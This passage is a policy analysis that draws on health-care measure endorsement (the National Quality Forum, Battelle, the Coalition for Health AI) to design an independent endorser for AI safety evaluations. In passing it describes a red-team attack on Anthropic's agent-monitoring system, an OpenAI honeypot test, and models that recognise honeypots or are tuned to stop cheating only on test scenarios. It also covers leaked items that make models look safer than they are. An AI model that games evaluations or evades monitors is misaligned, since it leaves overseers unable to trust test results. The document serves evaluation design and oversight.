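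But the Forum knew of other reasons to worry. Denham's non-profit gave the Forum $725,000 between 2006 and 2010, and a foundation affiliated with Cardinal Health gave $485,000 in 2007 and 2008. According to Romano, staff from Denham's non-profit chose the studies for the committee to review and drafted versions of the recommendations. The committee members were volunteers with dozens of topics to cover, so whoever prepared their papers had a lot of influence.

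The National Quality Forum was also slow to find the problem in its own report. Its *NQF Statement on Department of Justice Settlement* (2014) said the final version didn't refer to the specific skin preparation. That was true of the recommendation on surgery, but ProPublica found the same formula in the one on central lines. The Forum then began an audit, and its staff proposed substantive changes to the central-line recommendation.

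The National Quality Forum's *NQF Safe Practices and Related Processes* (2014) describes the new rules. From 2010, lawyers reviewed every disclosure form, and funders could no longer serve on endorsement committees that they supported. The Forum also stopped accepting money for endorsement work from anyone except governments and philanthropies. At the end of 2013, it added more specific questions to the form and required members to answer questions about each measure under review. A member with a potential conflict had to stay out of the discussion and the vote, and the Forum published these recusals on its website.

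The ban on funders would have been the most useful in Denham's case, because the Forum knew about his non-profit's donations and could have removed him whatever he wrote on the form. More detailed questions would have prompted an honest but forgetful member to disclose a contract, but wouldn't have stopped someone determined to hide one. The restriction to philanthropic money is weaker than it sounds, since both Denham's non-profit and the foundation affiliated with Cardinal Health might have qualified.

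Recusal had a cost too, as the exclusion of two sepsis experts from the SEP-1 review later showed.

### The government as customer

An endorser can also depend on the government for money. By 2012 nearly three-quarters of the Forum's $26 million in revenue came from its federal contract, according to ProPublica. CMS, the main user of endorsements, also chooses and pays the endorser. An endorser that turned down several measures CMS wanted would have reason to worry about the next contract, even if nobody at CMS mentioned it.

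It is hard to tell whether the endorser's reliance on its CMS contract has affected any votes. Committee members don't work for CMS, and they can reject measures it favours. But the endorser's staff, whose jobs depend on that contract, select the members and write the preliminary assessments. Battelle's 92% pass rate could reflect a wish to please CMS, or it could mean that most of the measures it receives are good.

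### The same routes in AI

AI developers have more control over their evaluators than CareFusion had over the Forum. They write many of the tests that their own release decisions depend on, as OpenAI did with its honeypot test. They also try to influence which dangers count. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress. The bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A threshold that high may be reasonable for blocking a release, but an endorser that used it to define importance would have little reason to review tests of everyday harms.

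Developers also decide what evaluators can see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outsiders need access to a model and the developer's permission to assess its risks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developers.

Two visits by METR, the non-profit evaluator, show how much an evaluation depends on the terms of the visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in that led to the honeypot test. The evaluators couldn't question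 the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A developer may also control what the public learns. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no editorial control, but they could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. These terms let a company withhold the evidence that would convince a sceptical reader of an embarrassing conclusion. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators should indicate whether the redacted parts matter.

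Some evaluators also depend on developers for money. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate its models from inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. They compare the market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, so agencies had a reason to rate generously.

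### What evaluators disclose about themselves

METR says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. She also named free access to models as a source of conflicting incentives.

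METR still depends on companies for a significant amount of free computing time on their models, which it discloses. If a company ended this arrangement, donors could pay for the computing time, but they couldn't provide access to a model that the company hasn't released. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can therefore still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them.

Disclosure has limits even at an organisation that takes it seriously. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels, from public to restricted within METR. METR needs some secrecy to gain access to AI companies, but an endorser that appointed METR staff to a committee would have to see more than the public information about that funding and those relationships.

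In *Support us*, Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds benchmarks, lists every donation of at least $70,000, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The grant makes Epoch AI less dependent on developers but more dependent on one donor, whose views about AI could influence what Epoch AI measures.

### Would strict recusal leave enough experts?

There are few qualified evaluators, and many have worked for AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees and warn of a "monoculture" in how the two groups think about risk. People who share assumptions tend to overlook the same faults, even if none of them owns stock in an AI company.

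The AI Evaluator Forum's standard would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own direct equity in it. This rule works well for evaluating a single company but less well for endorsement, because a general test of cheating produces scores for every company. A reviewer who owns shares in OpenAI has an interest in endorsing a test on which OpenAI does well and in rejecting one that favours a competitor.

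Suppose there are 80 qualified experts, and four large developers each have ties to a different group of 15. These invented numbers illustrate how much the rule matters.

| Rule | Experts left |
| --- | --- |
| Exclude people with ties to the one company under evaluation | 65 |
| Exclude people with ties to any of the four | 20 |
| Exclude current employees and shareholders of any of the four, assuming they are half of those with ties | 50 |

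An endorser couldn't fill a committee of 22 voters under the strictest rule, but it could under the third, because that rule lets people vote if they used to work for a developer but no longer have a financial stake. These voters might still hope to return to a well-paid job there, so the endorser could bar them from working for a developer for a year after their term.

The committee also needs a plan for recusals on individual tests. Under a 75% rule, six of 22 members can block an endorsement. If eight members step aside and nobody replaces them, four of the remaining 14 can block it. Recusals meant to reduce one group's influence would then increase another's, so the endorser should have substitutes available.

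Not every reviewer has to be an AI expert. A statistician who works on hospital measures could notice that a test has too few scenarios to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 8%. People who recently worked at a developer are more useful for finding faults left out of a submission, such as a model that recognises the test. They could give evidence and answer questions without voting.

Evaluators' views about AI can also create conflicts of interest. Someone who has warned for years that AI is dangerous may want a test to produce alarming results, while someone who expects great benefits may want reassuring ones. Kalkar and colleagues admit that such conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. An endorser can't sensibly exclude everyone with an opinion, but it can appoint people who disagree with each other.

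### The Coalition for Health AI

The closest AI precedent comes from health care. The Coalition for Health AI, which has thousands of members, wanted to certify laboratories that would test AI products before hospitals bought them. This would have been accreditation rather than endorsement, but it faced the same conflicts of interest.

Coalition leaders proposed a national network of laboratories in late 2023, and the government supported the plan early on. Two senior federal officials joined the Coalition's board as non-voting members when it became a non-profit in March 2024. The Coalition's members included Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

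Smaller companies objected at once. Reader (2024), writing for Politico, reported that large universities would probably host the laboratories. Julie Yoo, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, pointed out that some of the reviewing organisations ran their own programmes for new AI companies, so they might review their competitors. Brian Anderson, the Coalition's chief executive, replied that small firms should join if they wanted a say. His answer is weak because large companies have more staff to send to working groups. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reported that a Republican congresswoman said that May that the plan showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture".

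The Coalition (CHAI) published its draft rules in October 2024. They would require laboratories to disclose any conflicts of interest with developers and to meet ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories (CHAI, 2024). Anderson described a stricter rule to Healthcare Dive, under which laboratories couldn't have any financial connections with developers. CHAI also promised in *Building Trust in Health AI* that the results would be public.

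The first certified tester, which the Coalition announced in 2025, was a partnership between the company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's and Morehouse's. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported the terms:

- The developer of an AI model would pay for the test.
- The developer could decide whether to publish the results.
- Mount Sinai, which supplied patient data for the tests, was an investor in BeeKeeperAI.

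Mount Sinai's investment didn't necessarily break the rule, because BeeKeeperAI is the tester, not a developer under review. But a developer that pays for a test and can hide a bad result keeps most of the control that independent testing is supposed to remove.

By then Anderson had given up on the original plan. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the plan collapsed in early 2025, although the Coalition announced no change until June. Anderson said that hospitals were more interested in monitoring AI after they bought it. One rich hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. The magazine also found that some start-ups had agreed to share revenue with the Coalition instead of paying a membership fee, which gave the certifier a stake in companies whose products the laboratories might have tested.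 It disclosed that its own reporter had taken a job at a health care AI company after starting work on the story, which was a possible conflict of interest.

In an October 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, two senior health officials accused the Coalition of taking regulatory capture "to a whole new level" and refused to fund assurance laboratories. The plan had collapsed months earlier, so the article can't have been the main cause. But it did have consequences, as Microsoft and Amazon left the Coalition afterwards. In February 2026 the Coalition told its partner companies to stop calling themselves certified.

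Other organisations have taken up parts of the work. In August 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, certified a health system's responsible use of AI for the first time (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The lack of good tests remains a problem. In December Anderson said the industry's biggest obstacle was the lack of proof that AI tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

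The Coalition tested too little for anyone to know whether it would have favoured its large members, but its membership list alone made critics' accusation of bias plausible. An endorser of AI safety evaluations with OpenAI and Google as its main sponsors would have the same problem from the beginning.

### What each safeguard would cost

| Safeguard | Route that it mainly closes | Main weakness | Cost |
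| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Secret payments | Relies on honesty unless someone checks | Low |
| Recusal | Votes by people with a stake | Removes knowledge along with bias | High where experts are scarce |
| Seat quotas | Control by one group | Misses informal ties | Low |
| Published votes and drafts | Influence that outsiders can't trace | Members may fear a future employer | Low |
| Appeals on substance | Bad decisions, whatever the cause | Companies can use them to delay | Moderate to high |
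| Funding by levy | Developers choosing and paying their evaluators | Gives power to whoever runs the fund | High, and needs a law |

Disclosure takes little enough effort that the endorser should require it in any case, but it should also check a sample of the forms against other records. For example, it could require developers to list everyone they pay and compare those lists with the forms. Denham would then have needed the company's help to hide his contracts.

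Seat quotas can be precise. On a committee of 22 with a 75% threshold, a limit of five seats for developers' employees would prevent them from blocking a test on their own. The limit wouldn't cover an academic who was friendly to developers and hoped for a grant. Quotas might also have addressed the start-ups' complaint about the Coalition for Health AI better than inviting them to join did.

Publishing votes would have done little to check Denham, who had more influence over the text than a single vote would give him. The transcript and the draft were much more useful because they let ProPublica show that the final report contained something the committee hadn't agreed to. A public record of who changed each sentence would have been better still, and ordinary word-processing software can keep one. Publishing individual votes is riskier in AI, where a member who votes against a company's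 test may later want a job at that company.

Appeals on substance have the best record in these cases. 3M's objection led to a new review of the evidence, and the Forum corrected its draft without needing to know about Denham's contracts. The SEP-1 appeal, by contrast, failed on procedural grounds. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes over findings to a panel that had no part in the original evaluation. The panel would be funded from a reserve that neither the funders nor the original evaluators could block.

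3M was protecting its sales, and AI companies would appeal for similar reasons. A developer could challenge every test on which it scored badly. The endorser could discourage this by requiring the developer to identify a specific technical error or present new evidence, and by keeping the endorsement in force during the appeal.

A levy would do the most to reduce developers' influence over evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund, with an administrator who would choose and pay the evaluators. They cite the US board that oversees company auditors and collects mandatory fees from public companies. Two of the paper's four authors run an AI testing initiative and might benefit from such a fund, but the argument is sound regardless of who makes it.

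A voluntary fund would be easier to set up but much less independent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members. A company that disliked the results could stop contributing. The Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, would also control the fund at first.

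An endorser wouldn't need much money by these companies' standards. Battelle's $53 million contract averages about $11 million a year, slightly less than Denham's business allegedly received from CareFusion's parent. Five developers could cover that amount for about $2 million a year each, although the evaluations themselves would cost far more.

A levy doesn't stop a government that uses endorsements from also controlling the endorser's budget. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by fixing the fee for several years and giving the final say over the budget to a body that doesn't use the tests. This would also protect the endorser when the administration changes. After one such change, the new administration called the Coalition for Health AI a "syndicate".

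## Delay, cost and tests that go out of date

An honest review is of little use if it ends after the decision it was meant to inform. Health care can tolerate some delay, because a good measure of stroke care will probably still be good in three years. Even so, the National Quality Forum took longer than its main customer had planned.

### The 2012 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Forum's contract with the health department. GAO's *Health Care Quality Measurement* (2012) covers 63 projects between January 2010 and August 2011. The Forum had finished 26 of them, 18 of those late, and expected to miss its deadline on 14 of the 34 still under way. The delays ranged from about one month to twelve.

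All five projects in the part of the contract that covered new endorsements ran late. One of them, an outside study of how to make endorsement faster, took twice as long as planned.

| Project | Planned months | Actual or expected months | Measures endorsed by August 2011 | Of these, used or planned for use by the department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient outcomes | 14 | 13–19, depending on the phase | 38 | 6 |
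| Patient safety | 17 | 23–27 | 1 | 0 |
| Nursing homes | 10 | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| Child health | 11 | 16 | 41 | 8 |
| Study of the endorsement process | 9 | 18 | – | – |

The Forum attributed its delays to the large number of submissions, a need for more technical experts on its panels, and the time it took to get the owners of similar measures to align their definitions. The last of these alone delayed the patient safety project by about ten months. An AI endorser would probably have the same problems, since experts are scarce and several organisations already run overlapping tests of cheating.

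The health department was partly responsible because it skipped the annual performance evaluations that the contract required and reimbursed the Forum's costs, which gave the Forum little incentive to control them. The Forum replied that the deadlines were early estimates for unfamiliar work. That is fair for some projects, but the Forum had been endorsing measures since 2002.

GAO also found that the department had used, or planned to use, only 164 of the 344 measures it received under the contract, a total that counts some measures more than once. The share was lower for newly endorsed measures, at 31 of 101. That figure overstates the waste, because the Forum endorsed the 41 child health measures about two weeks before GAO stopped counting. Without them, the figure is 23 of 60, or 38%. Officials also pointed out that any developer could submit a measure, so some were never going to suit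 a federal programme.

Still, reviewers spent much of their time on measures the department had no plans to use. The nursing home measures arrived seven months late, though the department wanted most of them. An AI endorser could avoid some of this by starting with tests that already determine whether models are released.

### The timetable and cost today

Battelle is faster, with committees voting about three or four months after the full submission. Its autumn deadlines have hardly changed since the first cycle under its new process. eCQI Resource Center's *September informational webinar about fall 2023 measure submission process* lists deadlines of 2 October for the notice of intent and 1 November for the full submission. Battelle may be faster partly because one committee now decides instead of two, and comparison with competing measures is no longer a separate criterion.

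But Battelle runs only two cycles a year. If the deadlines are six months apart, a steward who finishes testing on 2 November waits almost six months to submit the measure and another three or four for a vote. So a decision comes about three to ten months after the measure is finished, or six or seven months on average.

CMS gives the cost of Battelle's contract as $13.7 million for the year from 27 February 2025 and expects to pay $14.4 million for the next. Dividing $13.7 million by the 59 measures that committees reviewed in fiscal year 2025 gives about $232,000 per review. (The fiscal year began five months before the contract year, so the match isn't exact.)

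That figure is too high, because the contract also pays for other work. Battelle's advisers considered 45 measures for Medicare programmes, and groups that align measures between Medicare and private insurers looked at 173 more. If all 277 reviews cost the same, each would come to about $49,000, but a full endorsement review probably takes more work than average. Neither figure includes what stewards spend on testing. A steward with good electronic data may need only an analyst, while the pneumonia measures required people to read hundreds of charts.

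AI companies could easily afford these reviews. At $232,000 each, 20 a year would cost $4.6 million. Experts' time is harder to get. If each of 22 voters spent 20 hours on a test, one review would take 440 hours, or 11 working weeks, from people who could otherwise be building better tests.

### A test beaten on its first use

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Eight months later, two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

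AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this network, which it calls Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

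| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But AISI had used its best knowledge and outside help to build a hard test, and it still misjudged how long it would last.

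A test is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The model's 100% score on ExploitBench, the security benchmark mentioned earlier, is another example.

A saturated test can still be useful for some purposes. A model that beats Zero Energy can break into a well-secured network that nobody is actively defending, which is a good reason for a warning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also differ in how long they needed. But the pass rate can't show which of the two is more dangerous, or whether either could beat a network with defenders. If an endorsement named the uses it covered, it could lapse for some and continue for others.

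### How much of a test's life a review uses up

Suppose a test stays useful for 12 months after its designers finish it. If a review takes eight months, only four months of endorsed use remain. The table shows the time left in other cases, including reviews of three and ten months, which are roughly the shortest and longest in Battelle's timetable.

| Time until a decision | Test useful for 6 months | For 12 months | For 24 months | For 5 years |
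| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 5 | 11 | 23 | 59 |
| 3 months | 3 | 9 | 21 | 57 |
| 8 months | 0 | 4 | 16 | 52 |
| 10 months | 0 | 2 | 14 | 50 |

An eight-month review takes up 13% of the useful life of a hospital measure that lasts five years, but two-thirds of the useful life of an AI test that lasts one. If the next full review came five years after the vote, as in health care, the AI test would remain endorsed for 56 months after it stopped being useful.

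These losses matter most if people have to wait for a test to be endorsed before they use it. When OpenAI judged Astra's cyber abilities, it used a test that its staff had built that summer, and it would have been reckless to ignore the results until a committee had met. If developers can use a test while it is under review, a delay means that they rely on it for some months without an independent check, as they do now.

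Some tests should also last longer than others. Stronger models will eventually solve any fixed set of hacking tasks. The tasks in OpenAI's honeypot test are impossible, so models can't make it outdated by solving them, but it will become outdated if models learn to recognise honeypots. An endorser would have to estimate how long each kind of test will stay useful, and AISI's experience suggests that these estimates will often be too long.

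### How endorsement can shorten a test's life

When a test decides whether a model is released, developers have a strong reason to train for it. That training does harm when it changes the model's behaviour on the test but hardly anywhere else.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs, and the developer trains it on scenarios much like the 25 in an endorsed test. Its cheating rate on the test could fall to zero while customers see no change. This can also happen unintentionally if staff try 30 versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, because they will tend to pick a version that happens to suit those 25 scenarios.

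Developers have the same incentive with any test that affects releases, but an endorsement could lead them all to focus on the same test. An endorser could check for the problem by writing new scenarios. If these varied as much as Gray Swan's appear to, 25 of them would give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which would easily distinguish a true rate of 10% from zero. Someone would have to keep writing new scenarios, though, because developers could learn from each set too.

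Review can also make test items public. Health care endorsers publish submissions for public comment, which does no harm to a measure of stroke care. But if an AI endorser published its test items, they could end up in the next model's training data.

Keeping the items within the committee would help, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the items, perhaps by pasting them into a chatbot to get a summary. The chance of at least one leak is then about 26% (1 − 0.995⁶⁰) with 60 readers, the size of Battelle's largest committees, and about 3% with six.

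Even with a small committee, testers also expose their test items whenever they run a model on its developer's servers, unless the developer agrees not to keep the items.

The effect of a leak depends on what the test measures. Leaked answers make a model look more capable, so a leaked test of hacking skill would raise a false alarm. A model that has seen the scenarios in a test of honesty or cheating might look safer than it is. An endorser should therefore be stricter about secrecy for tests of behaviour, even though a leaked question about weapons could do more direct harm.

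### Keeping an old method too long

Zero Energy might have had trouble qualifying under a standard based on AISI's earlier tests. An endorser might have required every simulated network to contain a planted weakness, so that testers could be sure a solution existed, and Zero Energy had none. But according to Constantin, when AISI removed the planted weakness, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its networks before.

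Health care has had a similar problem. The sepsis measure required a central venous catheter until trials undermined that requirement, several years after the measure was first endorsed. By the time such evidence appears, stewards and hospitals have usually invested in the existing version, so a critic has to show that a change is worth the expense. In AI, companies might write an endorsed test into contracts and safety policies, and a better test without endorsement would have to compete with it.

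Some old tests are worth keeping, because a regulator who wants to know whether models cheat less than last year needs scores from the same test in both years. An endorser could keep an old test for tracking trends while withdrawing its endorsement for release decisions.

### Provisional endorsement

An endorser could approve a test quickly and demand better evidence later. The Forum once did this through "time-limited endorsement", which gave a measure's developer 12 months after the vote to finish testing. During the period GAO audited, the Forum reviewed 80 measures with this status. The health department used or planned to use 63 of them, possibly because they filled urgent gaps.

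The Forum later abandoned time-limited endorsement, whose weakness is that a measure gets the label before anyone has completed the tests that would justify it. A hospital executive is unlikely to notice that the endorsement is provisional. The Forum's "trial use" status was more cautious because it didn't amount to endorsement, but permission to experiment with a test is of little help to a regulator who needs one this month.

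The deadline would also have to be much shorter in AI. If a test is useful for a year and its steward has a year to complete the evidence, the provisional period lasts for the test's whole useful life. Three months would be more sensible for an automated test, since testers can rerun it on a model at any time. Until the evidence is complete, the endorsement should allow the test to trigger a pause but not to clear a release.

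### Endorsing the method instead of the items

An endorser could approve the procedure for making a test and let the steward replace the tasks without another vote. The procedure would specify where the tasks come from, how many there are, how software grades them and which checks the steward must pass.

OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench shows why endorsing a benchmark's method once, and then checking only each new set of tasks, could work. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, says that the new version used security flaws from the previous three months and that Astra scored 39.0% on it. If that figure is right, the method was still useful after the original tasks had stopped distinguishing between the best models. If a committee took six months to endorse the method and staff then checked each new set of tasks in two weeks, a set that stayed useful for 12 months would get about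 eleven and a half months of endorsed use.

The endorser would give up some certainty that successive sets of tasks are equally hard. Astra's lower score could mean that it had seen answers to the old tasks, or that the new tasks are harder. To find out, the steward could run several older models on both sets. If their average falls from 60% to 40%, the new tasks are probably harder. The older models must have finished training before either set became public, or they may have seen the old answers too.

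Health care already allows a limited version of this. CMS describes optional annual updates in which stewards can report changes to a measure's specifications between full reviews. Replacing every task in an AI test is a bigger change than updating a billing code, so staff would need the power to send a suspicious set of tasks back to the committee.

The method itself can also go out of date. An endorser that had approved AISI's old procedure could for years have received new networks with planted weaknesses.

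### Confidential review

A few reviewers with secure access could examine the test items while the public saw only the method and the results of validity checks. NIST's voluntary testing programme already withholds its data from developers, so secrecy is practical. Restricting access this way would reduce leaks and might save time on public comments.

Secrecy would deprive the endorser of help from outsiders who have a reason to look for mistakes. The Forum changed its draft recommendation on skin antiseptics because 3M was able to read it and object. A secret committee could make a similar error without anyone knowing enough to object.

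One answer is to publish the items after the test is retired. Researchers could then check whether the committee missed obvious faults, and knowing this would give reviewers more reason to be careful. The wait would be acceptable for a test used for only a year. Questions about making weapons would have to stay secret for longer, perhaps permanently, so those reviews would need a second group of experts with security clearances to check them.

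### Expiry when new models arrive

An AI test may go out of date on the day a new model comes out, so a fixed review date is a poor way to decide when an endorsement ends. The endorser could decide in advance which results would end it. A test of hacking skill might lose its endorsement for ranking models once two of them succeed in more than 90% of runs. A test of cheating might lose its endorsement once models do much better on old scenarios than on new ones.

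This would make planning harder for developers. A company could build its safety policy around a test that then loses its endorsement a week before a release. The endorser would also need to monitor new scores continuously, which costs more than a review every five years.

More seriously, the endorsement would expire just when a more capable model arrived and people most wanted a trustworthy test. The endorser should therefore say in advance what a decision-maker may conclude when a test lapses. For Zero Energy, the rule might be that a perfect score shows a dangerous ability but doesn't show its upper limit. A developer then couldn't argue that the evidence against its model had lapsed with the test.

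### Quicker committees and AI reviewers

An endorser could cut some delay without reviewing tests much less carefully. It could accept submissions at any time instead of twice a year, which would save stewards about three months on average, but it would have fewer chances to compare similar tests side by side. It could also read the design while testers were still building the test, as the National Cyber Security Centre did for Zero Energy, though it would then have to check that the finished test matched the design.

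After the outside study of its process, the Forum cut its members' voting period from 30 days to 15 and began asking for measures earlier. It expected these and other changes to save three or four months per project without lowering standards. Much of an AI review could be shortened just as easily, because a committee can identify a missing margin of error and ask for it in far less than six months.

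CMS plans to test an AI tool to help review quality measures. A similar tool for AI evaluations could recalculate a test's reliability, look for missing information and try to cheat on the test within a day or so. But the most capable models come from companies whose products the tests measure. A committee that used an OpenAI model to review tests of OpenAI models would at least need to repeat the work with a competitor's model and have people check the findings that affect the vote.

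### Emergency use of unendorsed tests

Sometimes a regulator can't wait for any review. One provision that GAO cites lets the health department use an unendorsed measure where the Forum hasn't endorsed a practical one, as long as the department first considers measures that a consensus organisation has endorsed or adopted. An AI law could include a similar exception.

The audit shows what can go wrong when a deadline comes first. The department wanted electronic versions of 44 existing measures for a programme that pays doctors and hospitals to adopt digital records. The Forum supplied them in July 2010, and the department published them that month with coding errors. It didn't receive corrected versions until December. By the time of the audit, it hadn't tested whether hospitals and doctors could collect the data as intended. GAO later recorded the department's explanation that such testing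 was unnecessary because people had been using the measures and reporting the results.

That explanation is partly reasonable, because widespread reporting is some evidence that a measure is feasible. But doctors and hospitals can report an inaccurate number every year. The department had effectively turned an urgent exception into permanent approval.

An exception for AI tests would need a firm end date. A regulator might use an unendorsed test to delay a release for up to 60 days, publish its reasons and submit the test for review immediately. The regulator would have little reason to seek endorsement if it could renew the exception at will, but a developer could wait out the 60 days if no renewal were allowed. A single extension with a committee's consent might be a sensible compromise.
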